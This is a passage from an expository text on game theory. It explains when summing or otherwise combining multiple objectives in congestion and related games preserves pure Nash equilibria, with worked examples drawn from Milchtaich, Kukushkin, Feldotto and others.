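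Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, built a theory on this weaker information, and its central condition is the single-crossing property. For any two actions a′ > a and any two combinations b′ ≥ b of the others' actions, it requires that

- if u_i(a′, b) ≥ u_i(a, b), then u_i(a′, b′) ≥ u_i(a, b′);
- if u_i(a′, b) > u_i(a, b), then u_i(a′, b′) > u_i(a, b′).

If each player's gain from moving up can change from negative to positive but never back as the others move up, then each player's highest best reply never falls. Starting from the top and following best replies downwards therefore still reaches a pure equilibrium. The condition depends only on how each player ranks outcomes, so it still holds after any strictly increasing function is applied to a player's payoffs. When an action has several components, a similar condition called quasisupermodularity must also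 hold among them. *Strategic complementarity in games* notes that adding payoffs can break either condition.

Single crossing can fail when, for example, two commuters each choose whether to drive or cycle. Driving saves the first commuter 30 minutes if the other cycles and 10 if the other drives, but it costs an amount of money that the first commuter values at 20 minutes. The second commuter's employer pays for travel. The two have to meet on arrival, so the second loses 10 minutes unless they travel the same way.

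| First commuter's gain from driving | Second commuter cycles | Second commuter drives |
|---|---|---|
| Time | +30 | +10 |
| Money | −20 | −20 |
| Total | +10 | −10 |

Single crossing holds for both commuters in each objective, with driving as the higher action. Both driving is an equilibrium when only time counts, and both cycling is an equilibrium when only money counts. When the two payoffs are added, the first commuter wants to do the opposite of the second, while the second wants to do the same as the first, so there is no pure equilibrium.

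The example works because the cost of 20 lies between the two time savings. Sarver proves that such a cost always exists when the gains shrink as others move up. If each step up costs the player a fixed price, single crossing survives at every price if and only if the original payoffs had increasing differences, the condition that supermodular games place on a player's gains. Payoffs with single crossing but not increasing differences therefore keep the guarantee with one objective, but adding a linear cost can break it.

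Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for every nonnegative weighted sum of two objectives to keep single crossing. Wherever moving up gains in one objective and loses in the other, the ratio of the loss to the gain must not rise as the others move up further. For the first commuter, the ratio rises from 20/30 to 20/10, so the condition fails. If driving saved 10 minutes when the other cycled and 30 when the other drove, the ratio would fall from 2 to 2/3, and the guarantee would hold for any shared weights. With more than two objectives, checking each pair is enough.

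Quah and Strulovici were mainly interested in uncertainty, where the weights are probabilities. If a firm's profits have increasing differences in every state, its utility from those profits has single crossing in every state, but usually loses increasing differences unless the utility function is linear. Averaging over states can then destroy single crossing as well.

### Zero-sum, common-interest and other games

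If two players' payoffs sum to zero in every objective and both players use the same weights, their weighted payoffs also sum to zero. But a zero-sum game need not have a pure equilibrium, and summing objectives can remove one. For example, Matching Pennies can be split into two objectives, one with nonzero payoffs only when person 1 shows heads and the other only when person 1 shows tails. Each objective alone has a pure equilibrium, but their sum is Matching Pennies, which has none.

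| | Heads objective | Tails objective | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both heads** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Person 1 heads, person 2 tails** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Person 1 tails, person 2 heads** | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Both tails** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are person 1's winnings. The heads objective has a saddle point where both people choose tails, so person 1 avoids the bet, and the tails objective has one where both choose heads. Shapley's condition holds for each objective but not for their sum.

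Mixing zero-sum and common-interest objectives guarantees even less, because every two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. In the common-interest game, each player receives (u_1 + u_2)/2. In the zero-sum game, player 1 receives (u_1 − u_2)/2 and player 2 receives (u_2 − u_1)/2.

If all players receive identical payoff vectors and share one utility function, they all assign the same number to each profile. The scalarised game is then a common-interest game, so it has a pure equilibrium. This holds for any utility function, even one that isn't increasing.

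The sum of two dominance-solvable games need not be dominance solvable. In Matching Pennies, giving person 1 a bonus of 3 for showing heads makes heads dominant, and giving the same bonus for tails instead makes tails dominant. Both games are dominance solvable, but in their sum person 1 gets the bonus whichever side they show, so the sum is Matching Pennies at double stakes plus a constant 3 for person 1.

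The sum of symmetric two-action games is also a symmetric two-action game, so it keeps the guarantee. Games of perfect information keep it under any change to the payoffs, provided that the players move in the same order and see the same moves in every objective. This is because working backwards from the end finds a pure-strategy equilibrium whatever the payoffs are.

In the table, "No" in the middle column means only that the new game may fall outside the class. The pure equilibria are unchanged, so leaving the class matters only if we then add another objective.

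| Class | Closed under strictly increasing functions of each player's payoff? | Closed under sums with shared positive weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact potential, including congestion games | No, but an ordinal potential remains | Yes |
| Weighted potential | No, but an ordinal potential remains | Only if each player has the same weight in every objective's potential |
| Ordinal or generalised ordinal potential | Yes | No |
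| Supermodular | No, but single crossing remains | Yes, if actions have the same order in every objective |
| Single crossing, one-component actions | Yes | Only under Quah and Strulovici's condition |
| Dominance solvable | Yes | No |
| Perfect information | Yes | Yes, if the order of moves is the same |
| Symmetric, two actions | Yes, if all players use the same function | Yes |
| Zero-sum with Shapley's condition | No | No, though the sum is zero-sum |
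| Common-interest | Yes, if all players use the same function | Yes |

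## What if players weigh the objectives differently?

A weighted sum of congestion games is always a congestion game if all players use the same weights, but people rarely agree on weights. A well-paid commuter might pay €10 to save 15 minutes where a student might not. Disagreement between just two players can remove the guarantee of a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

### Two players who disagree

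In a two-player game with four resources, a1, a2, b1 and b2, using a resource alone costs nothing. If both players use the same a-resource, each incurs the cost vector (1, 0), which could mean a minute's delay and no charge. If both use the same b-resource, each incurs (0, 1), a charge of one euro and no delay. Player 1 chooses between {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}, and player 2 between {a1, b2} and {a2, b1}. Whatever they choose, they share exactly one resource.

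| | Player 2 uses {a1, b2} | Player 2 uses {a2, b1} |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses {a1, b1}** | share a1: (1, 0) each | share b1: (0, 1) each |
| **Player 1 uses {a2, b2}** | share b2: (0, 1) each | share a2: (1, 0) each |

If only time counts, both players want to share a b-resource, and each cell where they do is an equilibrium. If only money counts, the same is true of the a-resources. When both players use the same weights, their weighted totals of time and money are always equal, so the cell with the lowest total is an equilibrium.

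Suppose player 1 has weights (1, 2) and player 2 has weights (2, 1). A shared a-resource then costs player 1 one unit and player 2 two units, while a shared b-resource costs player 1 two units and player 2 one unit.

| | Player 2 uses {a1, b2} | Player 2 uses {a2, b1} |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses {a1, b1}** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 uses {a2, b2}** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

Player 1 wants to share an a-resource, player 2 wants to share a b-resource, and either can change which one they share by switching alone. This is Matching Pennies again, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

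The weights need not be far apart. With weights (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) there is still no pure equilibrium, although nobody ever gains more than 0.01 by switching. In general, players who almost agree have a profile that is almost an equilibrium. Start from a pure equilibrium under some shared weights w_k, and let w_ik be player i's own weights. If a switch changes player i's cost in objective k by Δc_k, it changes their weighted cost by

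Σ_k w_ik Δc_k = Σ_k w_k Δc_k + Σ_k (w_ik − w_k) Δc_k.

The first sum on the right is at least zero, because nobody gains by switching under the shared weights. So player i can gain at most Σ_k |w_ik − w_k| × |Δc_k|, which is small when player i's weights are close to the shared ones.

### Private weights give each player their own costs

With shared weights, each resource has one weighted cost that is the same for every user. With private weights, a resource r that costs each of its x users c_r^k(x) in objective k has a weighted cost to player i of

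c_ir(x) = Σ_k w_ik c_r^k(x),

which depends on who is paying. Game theorists call a game with such costs a player-specific congestion game, and Rosenthal's proof does not cover it.

The translation also works in reverse. Take any player-specific congestion game with n players and define n objectives, where everyone has player k's costs in objective k. Each objective is then an ordinary congestion game. If each player puts weight 1 on their own objective and 0 on the others, the scalarised game is the original game. Milchtaich showed that player-specific congestion games can represent every finite game, so ordinary congestion games combined with private weights can too. Knowing that each objective is a congestion game therefore doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium when players choose their own weights. Checking individual games is also hard. Ackermann and Skopalik (2008), in *Complexity of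 Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games*, proved that deciding whether such a game on a network has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even with two players.

We need a further restriction, either on what players can choose or on how the objectives depend on the other players.

### When each player picks one resource

*Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) studies games in which each player chooses a single resource and the payoff from a resource never rises as more players use it. Payoffs can otherwise differ between players in any way. One application is animals choosing where to feed. In a 1979 experiment, six sticklebacks could feed at either end of a tank, and on average they split in proportion to the food supplied at each end, so no fish could eat faster by moving.

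Every game of this type has a pure equilibrium. The proof adds the players one at a time. Suppose the players so far are in equilibrium, and a new player takes the resource they like best. That resource now has one more user, so only its users can want to leave. If one of them does, that player moves to their own best alternative, which then has the extra user, and so on.

When a player in this chain moves to a resource, that resource has one extra user and all the others are at their lowest numbers. The player chose it under those conditions, and later moves can only make it less crowded or the alternatives more crowded, so the player has no reason to move again. The chain therefore ends after at most one move per player. When it ends, players who never moved also have no reason to, since their alternatives are at least as crowded as before the newcomer arrived. Building an n-player equilibrium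 this way takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps.

For vector payoffs, this means that a pure equilibrium still exists when players weigh the objectives differently, provided each player picks one resource, all weights are nonnegative, and no objective improves as more players use a resource. Without the last condition, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two commuters choose between two identical roads. Each road takes 10 minutes for one driver and 20 minutes if both use it, and has a €10 toll that its users split. The first commuter counts a euro as four minutes, and the second counts it as one. The first would then rather share a road and the second would rather drive alone, so one of them always wants to switch.

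| | Alone on a road | Sharing a road |
|---|---|---|
| Time and money | 10 min, €10 | 20 min, €5 |
| First commuter's cost | 50 | 40 |
| Second commuter's cost | 20 | 25 |

The first commuter wants company and the second wants to be alone, so one of them always wants to change roads.

Even when an equilibrium exists, players who keep switching to better options may not reach it. Milchtaich gives an example that we can restate as Ann, Ben and Carl choosing among three charging stations. Each has a favourite, a second choice and a station they never use.

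| | Favourite | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | station 3 | station 2 |
| **Ben** | station 1 | station 3 |
| **Carl** | station 2 | station 1 |
| **Cost if alone** | 0 | 2 |
| **Cost if shared by two** | 6 | 5 |

Start with Ann at station 2 and the other two at station 1. Then:

- Ann goes to station 3, cutting her cost from 2 to 0.
- Ben joins her there, from 6 to 5.
- Carl, now alone at station 1, goes to station 2, from 2 to 0.
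- Ann joins Carl, from 6 to 5.
- Ben, now alone at station 3, goes back to station 1, from 2 to 0.
- Carl joins him, from 6 to 5, and everyone is where they started.

Every move in the loop was a best reply, so the game has no potential of any kind. It does have two pure equilibria, one with everybody at their favourite and one with everybody at their second choice. The loop also depends on the order of moves. If Carl had moved before Ben after the first step, all three would have been at their favourites. Milchtaich proved that some sequence of best replies leads from any starting point to an equilibrium, so if the next player to move is chosen at random, the players eventually reach one.

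With only two resources, such as two roads, profitable switching cannot loop. In any loop, some driver's switch would bring road 2 to its busiest, and that driver would later have to return to road 1. They never would, because they preferred road 2 at its busiest to road 1 at the quietest it gets with them on it.

Players of different sizes are a more serious problem. We have seen that when everyone picks one resource from the same list and costs rise with use, neither unequal sizes nor player-specific costs remove the guarantee on their own, but the two together do. In Milchtaich's example, three players have sizes 1, 2 and 3. The largest can use a resource of its own, with a payoff of 2/9, or a common resource that gives each user 1 divided by the load. The common resource gives the largest player at least 1/4 if the middle player stays away and at most 1/5 otherwise, so the largest wants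 to do the opposite of the middle one. Milchtaich chose the other payoffs so that the middle player wants to do the opposite of the smallest, and the smallest the opposite of the largest. These three preferences cannot all be satisfied at once, so the game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

### Choosing several resources at once

Most congestion games let players use several resources. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific and Weighted Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) extended Milchtaich's theorem to matroid games, in which each player's allowed sets are the bases of a matroid. The defining property is that, for any two of a player's allowed sets S and S′, we can replace any resource in S that is not in S′ with some resource from S′ and get another allowed set (Takazawa, 2024, *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond*).

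Choosing any three machines from a list of ten has this property. So does choosing cables that connect a set of offices without a redundant link. Cutting one cable splits the network into two parts, and any other connecting plan contains a cable that rejoins them. Choosing a route through a road network usually does not have the property, because avoiding one road may mean taking two others.

The proof resembles Milchtaich's, but players place tokens on resources instead of choosing a single resource. Ackermann and colleagues add the tokens one at a time. In a matroid, a player with a new token can place it on the best available resource without moving the others. That resource now has one extra token, and if a player there is no longer playing a best reply, moving only their token on that resource restores one. Each time a token moves, its owner's cost for it falls, measured as if every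 resource had its extra token. No token therefore returns to a resource it has left, so the moves eventually end.

When a player chooses between one resource and two, a single extra user can make that player move two tokens at once, and the argument fails. Ackermann and colleagues show that the guarantee fails too. In their construction, player 1 chooses between {x} and {y, z}, and player 2 between {y} and {x, z}. The costs below omit a common scale factor.

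| Resource | Player 1 alone | Player 1 sharing | Player 2 alone | Player 2 sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 21 | 1 | 21 |
| y | 12 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| z | 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The players' total costs are then:

| | Player 2 uses {y} | Player 2 uses {x, z} |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses {x}** | 20, 5 | 21, 24 |
| **Player 1 uses {y, z}** | 19, 15 | 22, 11 |

Player 1 prefers {y, z} when player 2 plays {y}. Player 2 then prefers {x, z}, player 1 goes back to {x}, and player 2 goes back to {y}.

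Take any list of allowed sets and delete every set that includes a smaller allowed one. They prove that if the remaining sets are not the bases of a matroid, they contain a conflict of this type. Two players who each have a copy of that list can then have costs that rise with use and no pure equilibrium. So no weaker condition on each player's own list of options is enough to guarantee a pure equilibrium. However, the proof relies on choosing how the two players' resources overlap. A particular game that isn't a matroid game may still have a pure equilibrium because of how its lists overlap, or because the costs have a special form.

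The four-resource example fails the matroid condition. If player 1 replaces a1 in {a1, b1} with a resource from {a2, b2}, the result is {a2, b1} or {b1, b2}, and neither is allowed. If each player could choose any one a-resource and any one b-resource, the condition would hold, and the two players would use different resources.

### When only one objective depends on the others

Drivers who weigh travel time against a fixed toll have a pure equilibrium on any road network, however differently they value time. Other drivers affect the travel time, but each driver's toll depends only on their own route.

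Let S_i be player i's set of resources and v_i > 0 the weight they put on the shared objective. Let T_i(S_i) be the weighted total of all their other objectives, which depend only on S_i. Then

cost to player i = v_i × Σ c_r(x_r) + T_i(S_i), over the resources r in S_i.

Dividing a player's cost by a positive number does not change what they prefer, so we can divide by v_i. The first part is then the same for everyone with the same resources, and the second is a personal charge for each action. Let Φ be Rosenthal's sum for the shared objective, and define

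Ψ(S) = Φ(S) + Σ_i T_i(S_i)/v_i, over all players i.

Rosenthal showed that when player i switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as the player's shared cost. Player i's own term changes by as much as their personal charge, and the other players' terms stay the same. So Ψ changes by player i's change in cost divided by v_i. Ψ is therefore a weighted potential for the original game, and the profile that minimises it is a pure equilibrium. The argument doesn't need a matroid or costs that rise with use. The result still holds if some players have v_i = 0, because they can pick their best action without looking at the others, and we can treat them as fixed traffic.

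Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are the three drivers choosing between the short road, which takes 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the ring road, which takes 32. The short road now has a toll of €5 per driver. Ann counts a euro as one minute, Ben as two and Carl as four, so the toll counts as 5, 10 and 20 minutes for them respectively.

| On the short road | Rosenthal's sum | Tolls in minutes | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
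| Nobody | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Ann | 74 | 5 | 79 |
| Ben | 74 | 10 | 84 |
| Carl | 74 | 20 | 94 |
| Ann and Ben | 62 | 15 | 77 |
| Ann and Carl | 62 | 25 | 87 |
| Ben and Carl | 62 | 30 | 92 |
| All three | 60 | 35 | 95 |

Ψ is lowest, at 77, when Ann and Ben take the short road. If Ben joins Ann, his cost falls from 32 to 20 + 10 = 30, and Ψ falls by the same 2 minutes, from 79 to 77. Carl's cost would be 20 + 30 = 50 if he joined them, so he stays on the ring road.

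Fixed tolls of this kind are also a policy tool. *On the Existence of Optimal Taxes for Network Congestion Games* studies how to tax network links so that equilibria minimise total travel time when finitely many users differ in how much they mind paying. But if the toll rises with traffic or is split among the users, money becomes a second shared objective and the derivation fails.

There is an exception when the second shared objective is proportional to the first. If a car burns €0.10 of fuel per minute on every road, a driver with weights w_time and w_money effectively puts weight w_time + 0.1 × w_money on travel time, and we can divide the driver's costs by that weight instead. The rate must be the same on every road, because otherwise drivers with different weights scale the roads' costs by different factors. Gairing, Monien and Tiemann, in *Routing (Un-) Splittable Flow in Games with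 Player-Specific Linear Latency Functions* (2006), found that a game with such costs can lack a pure equilibrium with only three players and routes of at most two links.

When each player uses just one link, varying rates are harmless in the case that Gairing and colleagues studied, where player i pays a_ie × x on link e if it has x users. Private weights produce such costs if every objective on a link is proportional to its traffic. Their potential is a product instead of a sum: multiply together every player's factor a_ie for the link they use, and then the factorial of the number of users on each link. If a player moves from link j, which has x_j users, to link k, which has x_k, the product changes by the ratio

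a_ik (x_k + 1) / (a_ij x_j),

which is the player's new cost divided by their old one. The product therefore falls whenever the player gains.

In a congestion game with player-specific constants, players share a delay function, but each has their own constant for each resource. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* (Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues, 2007) lets the constant be added to the delay or multiplied with it, which covers both the toll example and the product potential. The paper proves that a generalised ordinal potential exists whenever players of equal size choose one link each. However, on a network where all players travel between the same two points, adding the constants makes finding an equilibrium PLS-complete, although it is easy without them if costs never fall with use.

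When players have unequal sizes, a pure equilibrium still always exists if the shared delays are linear. Mavronicolas and colleagues found a weighted potential for that case, on any sets of resources. With other delay functions, a pure equilibrium may not exist. In *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, Milchtaich (2009) built a game without one. It has eight players and five resources, and each player picks one resource. The shared cost rises at a decreasing rate, and players differ only in their sizes and fixed charges. Games of this type always have a pure equilibrium when there are three or fewer players.

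### Very large populations

Private weights also stop mattering if each player is a negligible part of a large population. Suppose each player in the four-resource example is replaced by a crowd of people who share that player's options and weights, and each resource's cost grows with the number of people using it. If half of each crowd takes each option, all four resources are equally busy, so nobody gains by switching. This split corresponds to the mixed equilibrium of the two-player game, but each person plays a pure strategy.

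In *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, Schmeidler (1973) proved the general theorem for a continuum of players. It requires that a player's payoff depend only on their own action and on how the whole population divides among the actions, and that it vary continuously with that division. Players can otherwise have any preferences. The theorem therefore covers drivers who value time differently, even when tolls change with traffic. With finitely many drivers, a pure equilibrium may not exist in that case.

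Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026), in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, apply the theorem to people who choose a destination as well as a route and who value the destinations differently. In one of their examples, a population of mass 9 chooses between two destinations. The first costs 33 + 6x to reach when a mass x goes there, and the second costs 4x. People's valuations of each destination are spread evenly between 0 and 3. In equilibrium, a mass of 0.5 goes to the first destination at a cost of 36, and 8.5 goes to the second at a cost of 34. Those who go to the first are the people who value it at least 2 more than the second.

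A hard capacity limit can remove the equilibrium again. Su and colleagues consider a single link with room for half of a population of mass 1. Each person values the trip at between 2 and 3, and their payoff from travelling is that value minus the mass of people travelling. Staying at home is worth 0. If at most half the population travels, everyone at home wants to join, because each would gain at least 1.5 and one person is too small to push the link over its limit. If more than half travel, exceeding the capacity makes the trip infinitely bad and every traveller wants to leave, so no division of the population is stable.

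Su and colleagues trace the failure to the definition of equilibrium, which lets a single person of zero size ignore the limit. The failure doesn't depend on different valuations, since the same argument works if everyone values the trip at 2.5. If only groups of positive size can deviate, any division with half the people on the link is an equilibrium, because no group can join without overfilling it. Charging for the link gives an equilibrium under either definition. With a total charge of 2, a trip costs 2.5 when half the people travel, and exactly the half who value it at more than 2.5 will travel.

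With finitely many drivers, the limit does not rule out a pure equilibrium. If ten drivers want to use a link with room for five, we can treat the limit as a prohibitive cost from the sixth user onwards. Each driver's valuation of the trip depends only on their own choice, so Rosenthal's sum plus the personal terms is still a potential, and the game has a pure equilibrium with five drivers on the link.

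## What if payoffs are combined in a nonlinear way?

A weighted sum with shared weights turns several congestion games into one, but people do not always trade objectives at a fixed rate. A ten-minute delay matters much more to a commuter who is already late than to one with time to spare. A single nonlinear function can describe both commuters, so a game may have no pure equilibrium even when all players use the same function to judge outcomes.

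### One function shared by everyone

In the four-resource game with private weights, the players always share exactly one resource. Each player loses a minute if it is an a-resource and a euro if it is a b-resource. Either player can change the shared resource's type by switching alone.

Suppose that, whatever the players do, player 1 must also pay three euros and player 2 must also wait three minutes. Each player wants to minimise x² + y², where x is their total time in minutes and y is their total cost in euros.

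| | Sharing an a-resource | Sharing a b-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's total | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |
| Player 1's x² + y² | 10 | 16 |
| Player 2's total | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Player 2's x² + y² | 16 | 10 |

Player 1 wants to share an a-resource and player 2 wants to share a b-resource, so this is Matching Pennies again. Each objective alone still gives a congestion game, because we can treat an unavoidable cost as a resource that one player always uses and the other never uses.

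Under a weighted sum, the unavoidable euros or minutes would add the same constant to both of a player's options and so would not affect the choice. Squaring makes an extra unit worse the more a player already has. Player 1 has already paid three euros, so a fourth adds 16 − 9 = 7, while a first minute adds 1. For player 2, a fourth minute adds 7 and a first euro adds 1. Although both players use the same function, player 1 therefore acts as if euros had seven times the weight of minutes, and player 2 does the reverse.

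The same construction gives a counterexample for every shared function f that is continuous, strictly increasing in each objective, and not a strictly increasing transformation of a weighted sum. Let sharing an a-resource cost the vector p and sharing a b-resource cost the vector q. If f(p + z) < f(q + z) for some unavoidable costs z, but f(p + z′) > f(q + z′) for other unavoidable costs z′, then giving z to player 1 and z′ to player 2 produces a game with no pure equilibrium.

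To avoid this, f must rank two vectors the same way after we add the same costs to both. If x and y are equally bad under such a function, their midpoint must be just as bad. If the midpoint were worse than x, adding (y − x)/2 to both would show that y is worse than the midpoint, and so worse than x. Equally bad outcomes therefore lie on parallel straight lines (planes, with three objectives), which makes f an increasing function of a weighted sum. An example is (c₁ + 2c₂)², where c₁ and c₂ are the two costs. This is harmless because an increasing function of a single number never changes the pure equilibria.

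### Why adding up is special

Players in an ordinary congestion game already scalarise a vector when they add up their costs on the separate resources. What happens if they combine these costs in some other way?

Kukushkin (2004), in *Congestion Games Revisited*, which appeared as a journal article in 2007, proved that addition is necessary. Suppose each player combines resource costs with a rule that is continuous and strictly increasing in every cost. If these rules guarantee a pure equilibrium whatever the resources, strategies and cost functions, then they amount to addition: for some increasing function ν, the same for all players, each player ranks their options by the total

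Σ ν(c_r), over the resources r they use.

Rosenthal's theorem gives the converse, since we can simply treat ν(c_r) as the cost of resource r.

The reason is that any other rule lets us build a small game like Matching Pennies. For instance, *Rosenthal's potential and a discrete version of the Debreu–Gorman Theorem* (Kukushkin, 2014) showed that the order of the costs must not matter. Suppose two people each visit two offices and mind waiting at the second office twice as much as at the first. A visit takes one hour alone and two hours if both people go there. Person 1 visits either A then B, or C then D. Person 2 visits either D then A, or B then C. They always have one office in common, which one person visits first and the other visits second. The person who visits it second has a cost of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and could reduce it to 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 by switching plans, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

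*Quasiseparable aggregation in games with common local utilities* (Kukushkin, 2019) gives similar games for two further requirements. All players must rank lists of costs the same way, and adding the same extra costs to two lists must not reverse their ranking.

The second requirement fails for a rule that averages a player's total cost and largest single cost. The example comes from *Congestion Games with Mixed Objectives* (Feldotto, Leder and Skopalik, 2018). The players have the same strategies as in the four-resource game, but each of player 1's strategies also includes a private resource that costs 32. An a-resource costs 14 alone and 28 if shared, and a b-resource costs 20 alone and 32 if shared.

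| | Sharing an a-resource | Sharing a b-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2's costs | 28 and 20 | 14 and 32 |
| Average of their sum and maximum | 38 | 39 |
| Player 1's costs | 28, 20 and 32 | 14, 32 and 32 |
| Average of their sum and maximum | 56 | 55 |

For player 2, sharing a b-resource raises the largest cost from 28 to 32, which outweighs the slightly lower sum. Player 1 already has a cost of 32, so the largest cost stays the same and only the sum matters. The two players therefore have different preferences, although they use the same rule and incur the same cost for each resource they share.

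A ranking of lists is separable if appending the same entries to two lists never changes which is better. By the Debreu–Gorman theorem, every continuous, strictly increasing and separable ranking of lists with at least three entries comes from adding up rescaled entries. This is why the requirement allows few ways of combining payoffs other than addition.

### When only the worst resource matters

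In a bottleneck congestion game, a player's cost is the largest cost among their resources instead of the sum, just as data crosses a network only as fast as the slowest link allows. The maximum is not strictly increasing, because raising one of the smaller costs can leave it unchanged, so Kukushkin's necessity theorem does not apply. Every finite bottleneck game does have a pure equilibrium.

The proof replaces the j-th lowest resource cost that can occur in the game with Rʲ, where R is larger than the number of resources in any strategy. If a switch lowers a player's largest cost from the j-th lowest to something below it, the player's replacement costs add up to at least Rʲ before the switch and less than R × Rʲ⁻¹ = Rʲ after it. Every profitable switch in the bottleneck game is therefore also profitable when players add the replacement costs. The game with added costs is an ordinary congestion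 game, so its Rosenthal sum falls with every such switch.

Suppose sender 1 can use either links X and Y together or only link Z, and sender 2 can use either Y or Z. Link X costs 2. Link Y costs 1 if one sender uses it and 4 if both do, and link Z costs 3 if one sender uses it and 5 if both do. Each strategy uses at most two links, so R can be 3, and the costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243.

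| Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Largest costs of the two senders | Costs in Rosenthal's sum, worst first | Sum after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Y | 4, 4 | 4, 2, 1 | 93 |
| X and Y | Z | 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 39 |
| Z | Y | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 30 |
| Z | Z | 5, 5 | 5, 3 | 270 |

Both profiles in which the senders avoid each other are equilibria. Instead of using powers of 3, we could compare the lists in the fourth column directly, first by their worst entry, then by the second worst, and so on. A profitable switch always improves the list in this lexicographic order. The worst entry alone is not a potential, since it stays the same when a player with lower costs gains.

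Kukushkin's 2014 paper on Rosenthal's potential generalises this argument. A rule is quasi-separable if some separable ranking agrees with all of the rule's strict preferences between lists. The ranking may also break the rule's ties, as the lexicographic order does for the maximum. If every player's rule agrees with the same separable ranking in this way, using that ranking to compare the lists of costs in Rosenthal's sum gives a potential. Players may then use different rules. For example, one may look only at the worst cost while another uses the second worst to break ties.

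However, Kukushkin proved that any separable ranking based on finitely many possible costs combines addition with lexicographic comparison. In any given finite game, a sum of suitably rescaled costs can replace the ranking, as it did with the powers of 3. Kukushkin therefore notes that one can read the result either as an extension of Rosenthal's theorem or as a proof that the theorem can't really be extended.

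The 2019 paper gives a rule that combines addition with taking the minimum. When all payoffs are positive, a player multiplies them, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Otherwise, the player uses only the lowest payoff. According to the paper, it is still an open question whether guaranteeing a pure equilibrium requires quasi-separable rules in general, because the paper's small games establish only some of the properties of such rules.

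Kukushkin (2017) proved in *Inseparables* that addition is the only way of combining resource costs that guarantees an exact potential. The four-step test shows how taking the maximum fails. Suppose player 1 always uses a resource that costs 5, and adds either a free resource or resource A, which costs 1 alone and 7 if shared. Player 2 chooses between A and another free resource. Both players start on their free resources.

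| Switch | Change if players add costs | Change if only the largest cost counts |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 joins A | 5 → 6: +1 | 5 → 5: 0 |
| Player 2 joins A | 0 → 7: +7 | 0 → 7: +7 |
| Player 1 leaves A | 12 → 5: −7 | 7 → 5: −2 |
| Player 2 leaves A | 1 → 0: −1 | 1 → 0: −1 |
| **Sum** | **0** | **4** |

Bottleneck games have the compensating advantage of a strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can switch together so that every member gains. Kukushkin (2014) proved in *Strong equilibrium in games with common and complementary local utilities* that one always exists if players care only about their worst resource and extra users never make a resource better.

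To prove this, suppose a group switches strategies and every member gains. If an outsider's cost rises, they must now share their worst resource with a group member. That member's new cost is at least as high as the outsider's, and the member's old cost was higher still. So everyone who loses ends up with a lower cost than some group member had before the switch. If we list the players' costs from worst to best, the list improves with each such switch, so the process must end.

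The condition on extra users matters. Suppose two players each choose between resource A, which pays 0 alone and 2 if shared, and resource B, which pays 3 alone and 1 if shared. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, so both players pick B although both would gain by moving to A together. Kukushkin also proved a converse. Among continuous rules, counting only the worst resource is essentially the only way to guarantee, whatever the rest of the game, a pure equilibrium such that no other outcome is better for every player.

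### Rules between the sum and the maximum

Many services depend on all their parts but suffer most from the weakest. Feldotto, Leder and Skopalik (2018), in *Congestion Games with Complementarities*, model this with L_p norms, under which a player's cost is

(Σ c_rᵖ)^(1/p), over the resources r they use, with p ≥ 1.

The p-norm of the costs is their sum when p = 1 and approaches their maximum as p grows. Costs of 3 and 4 combine to 7 when p = 1, to 5 when p = 2, and to nearly 4 when p is large.

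If all players have the same p, a pure equilibrium always exists. Replacing every resource cost c with cᵖ gives an ordinary congestion game, and taking the p-th root of the total does not change any player's ranking of outcomes.

If two players have different values of p, the guarantee fails, however close the values are. A counterexample replaces each a-resource in the four-resource game with a pair of resources that cost 1 each when shared. Every resource is still free for a lone user. The players then always share either a pair of a-resources or a single b-resource. Sharing a pair costs 2^(1/p), which is lower for the player with the higher p. If sharing a b-resource costs an amount between the two players' values of 2^(1/p), they disagree about which is worse.

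With p = 1 for player 1 and p = 2 for player 2, Feldotto and colleagues set the b-cost to 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Player 2's figures are sums of squares, without the square root.

| | Sharing two a-resources | Sharing one b-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 (p = 1) | 2 | 1.59 |
| Player 2 (p = 2) | 2 | 2.52 |

Player 1 would rather share the b-resource and player 2 the pair, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

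The damage is limited, because a profile close to an equilibrium always exists. Let p and q be the lowest and highest values among the players, and d the largest number of resources in any strategy. Feldotto and colleagues proved that some profile lets no player cut their cost by more than a factor of

d^((1/p − 1/q)/2).

For p = 1, q = 2 and d = 4, this is about 1.41. The proof uses an exponent z, with 1/z halfway between 1/p and 1/q, and minimises Rosenthal's sum for the costs raised to the power z. At the minimum, no player could gain if all players used z. For lists of at most d costs, replacing z with a player's own exponent changes the ratio between two totals by at most the factor above. So a player who could gain by more than that factor would also gain under z, which is impossible.

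No smaller factor works for every game. With four resources per strategy, Feldotto and colleagues arrange the costs so that each player always faces either four costs of 1 or a single cost of 2.83. The combined cost is then 4 or 2.83 for the player with p = 1, and 2 or 2.83 for the player with p = 2, so one of the players can always cut their cost by a factor of 1.41. Deciding whether a particular game has a profile with a smaller factor is NP-hard.

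### Adding the sum and the maximum

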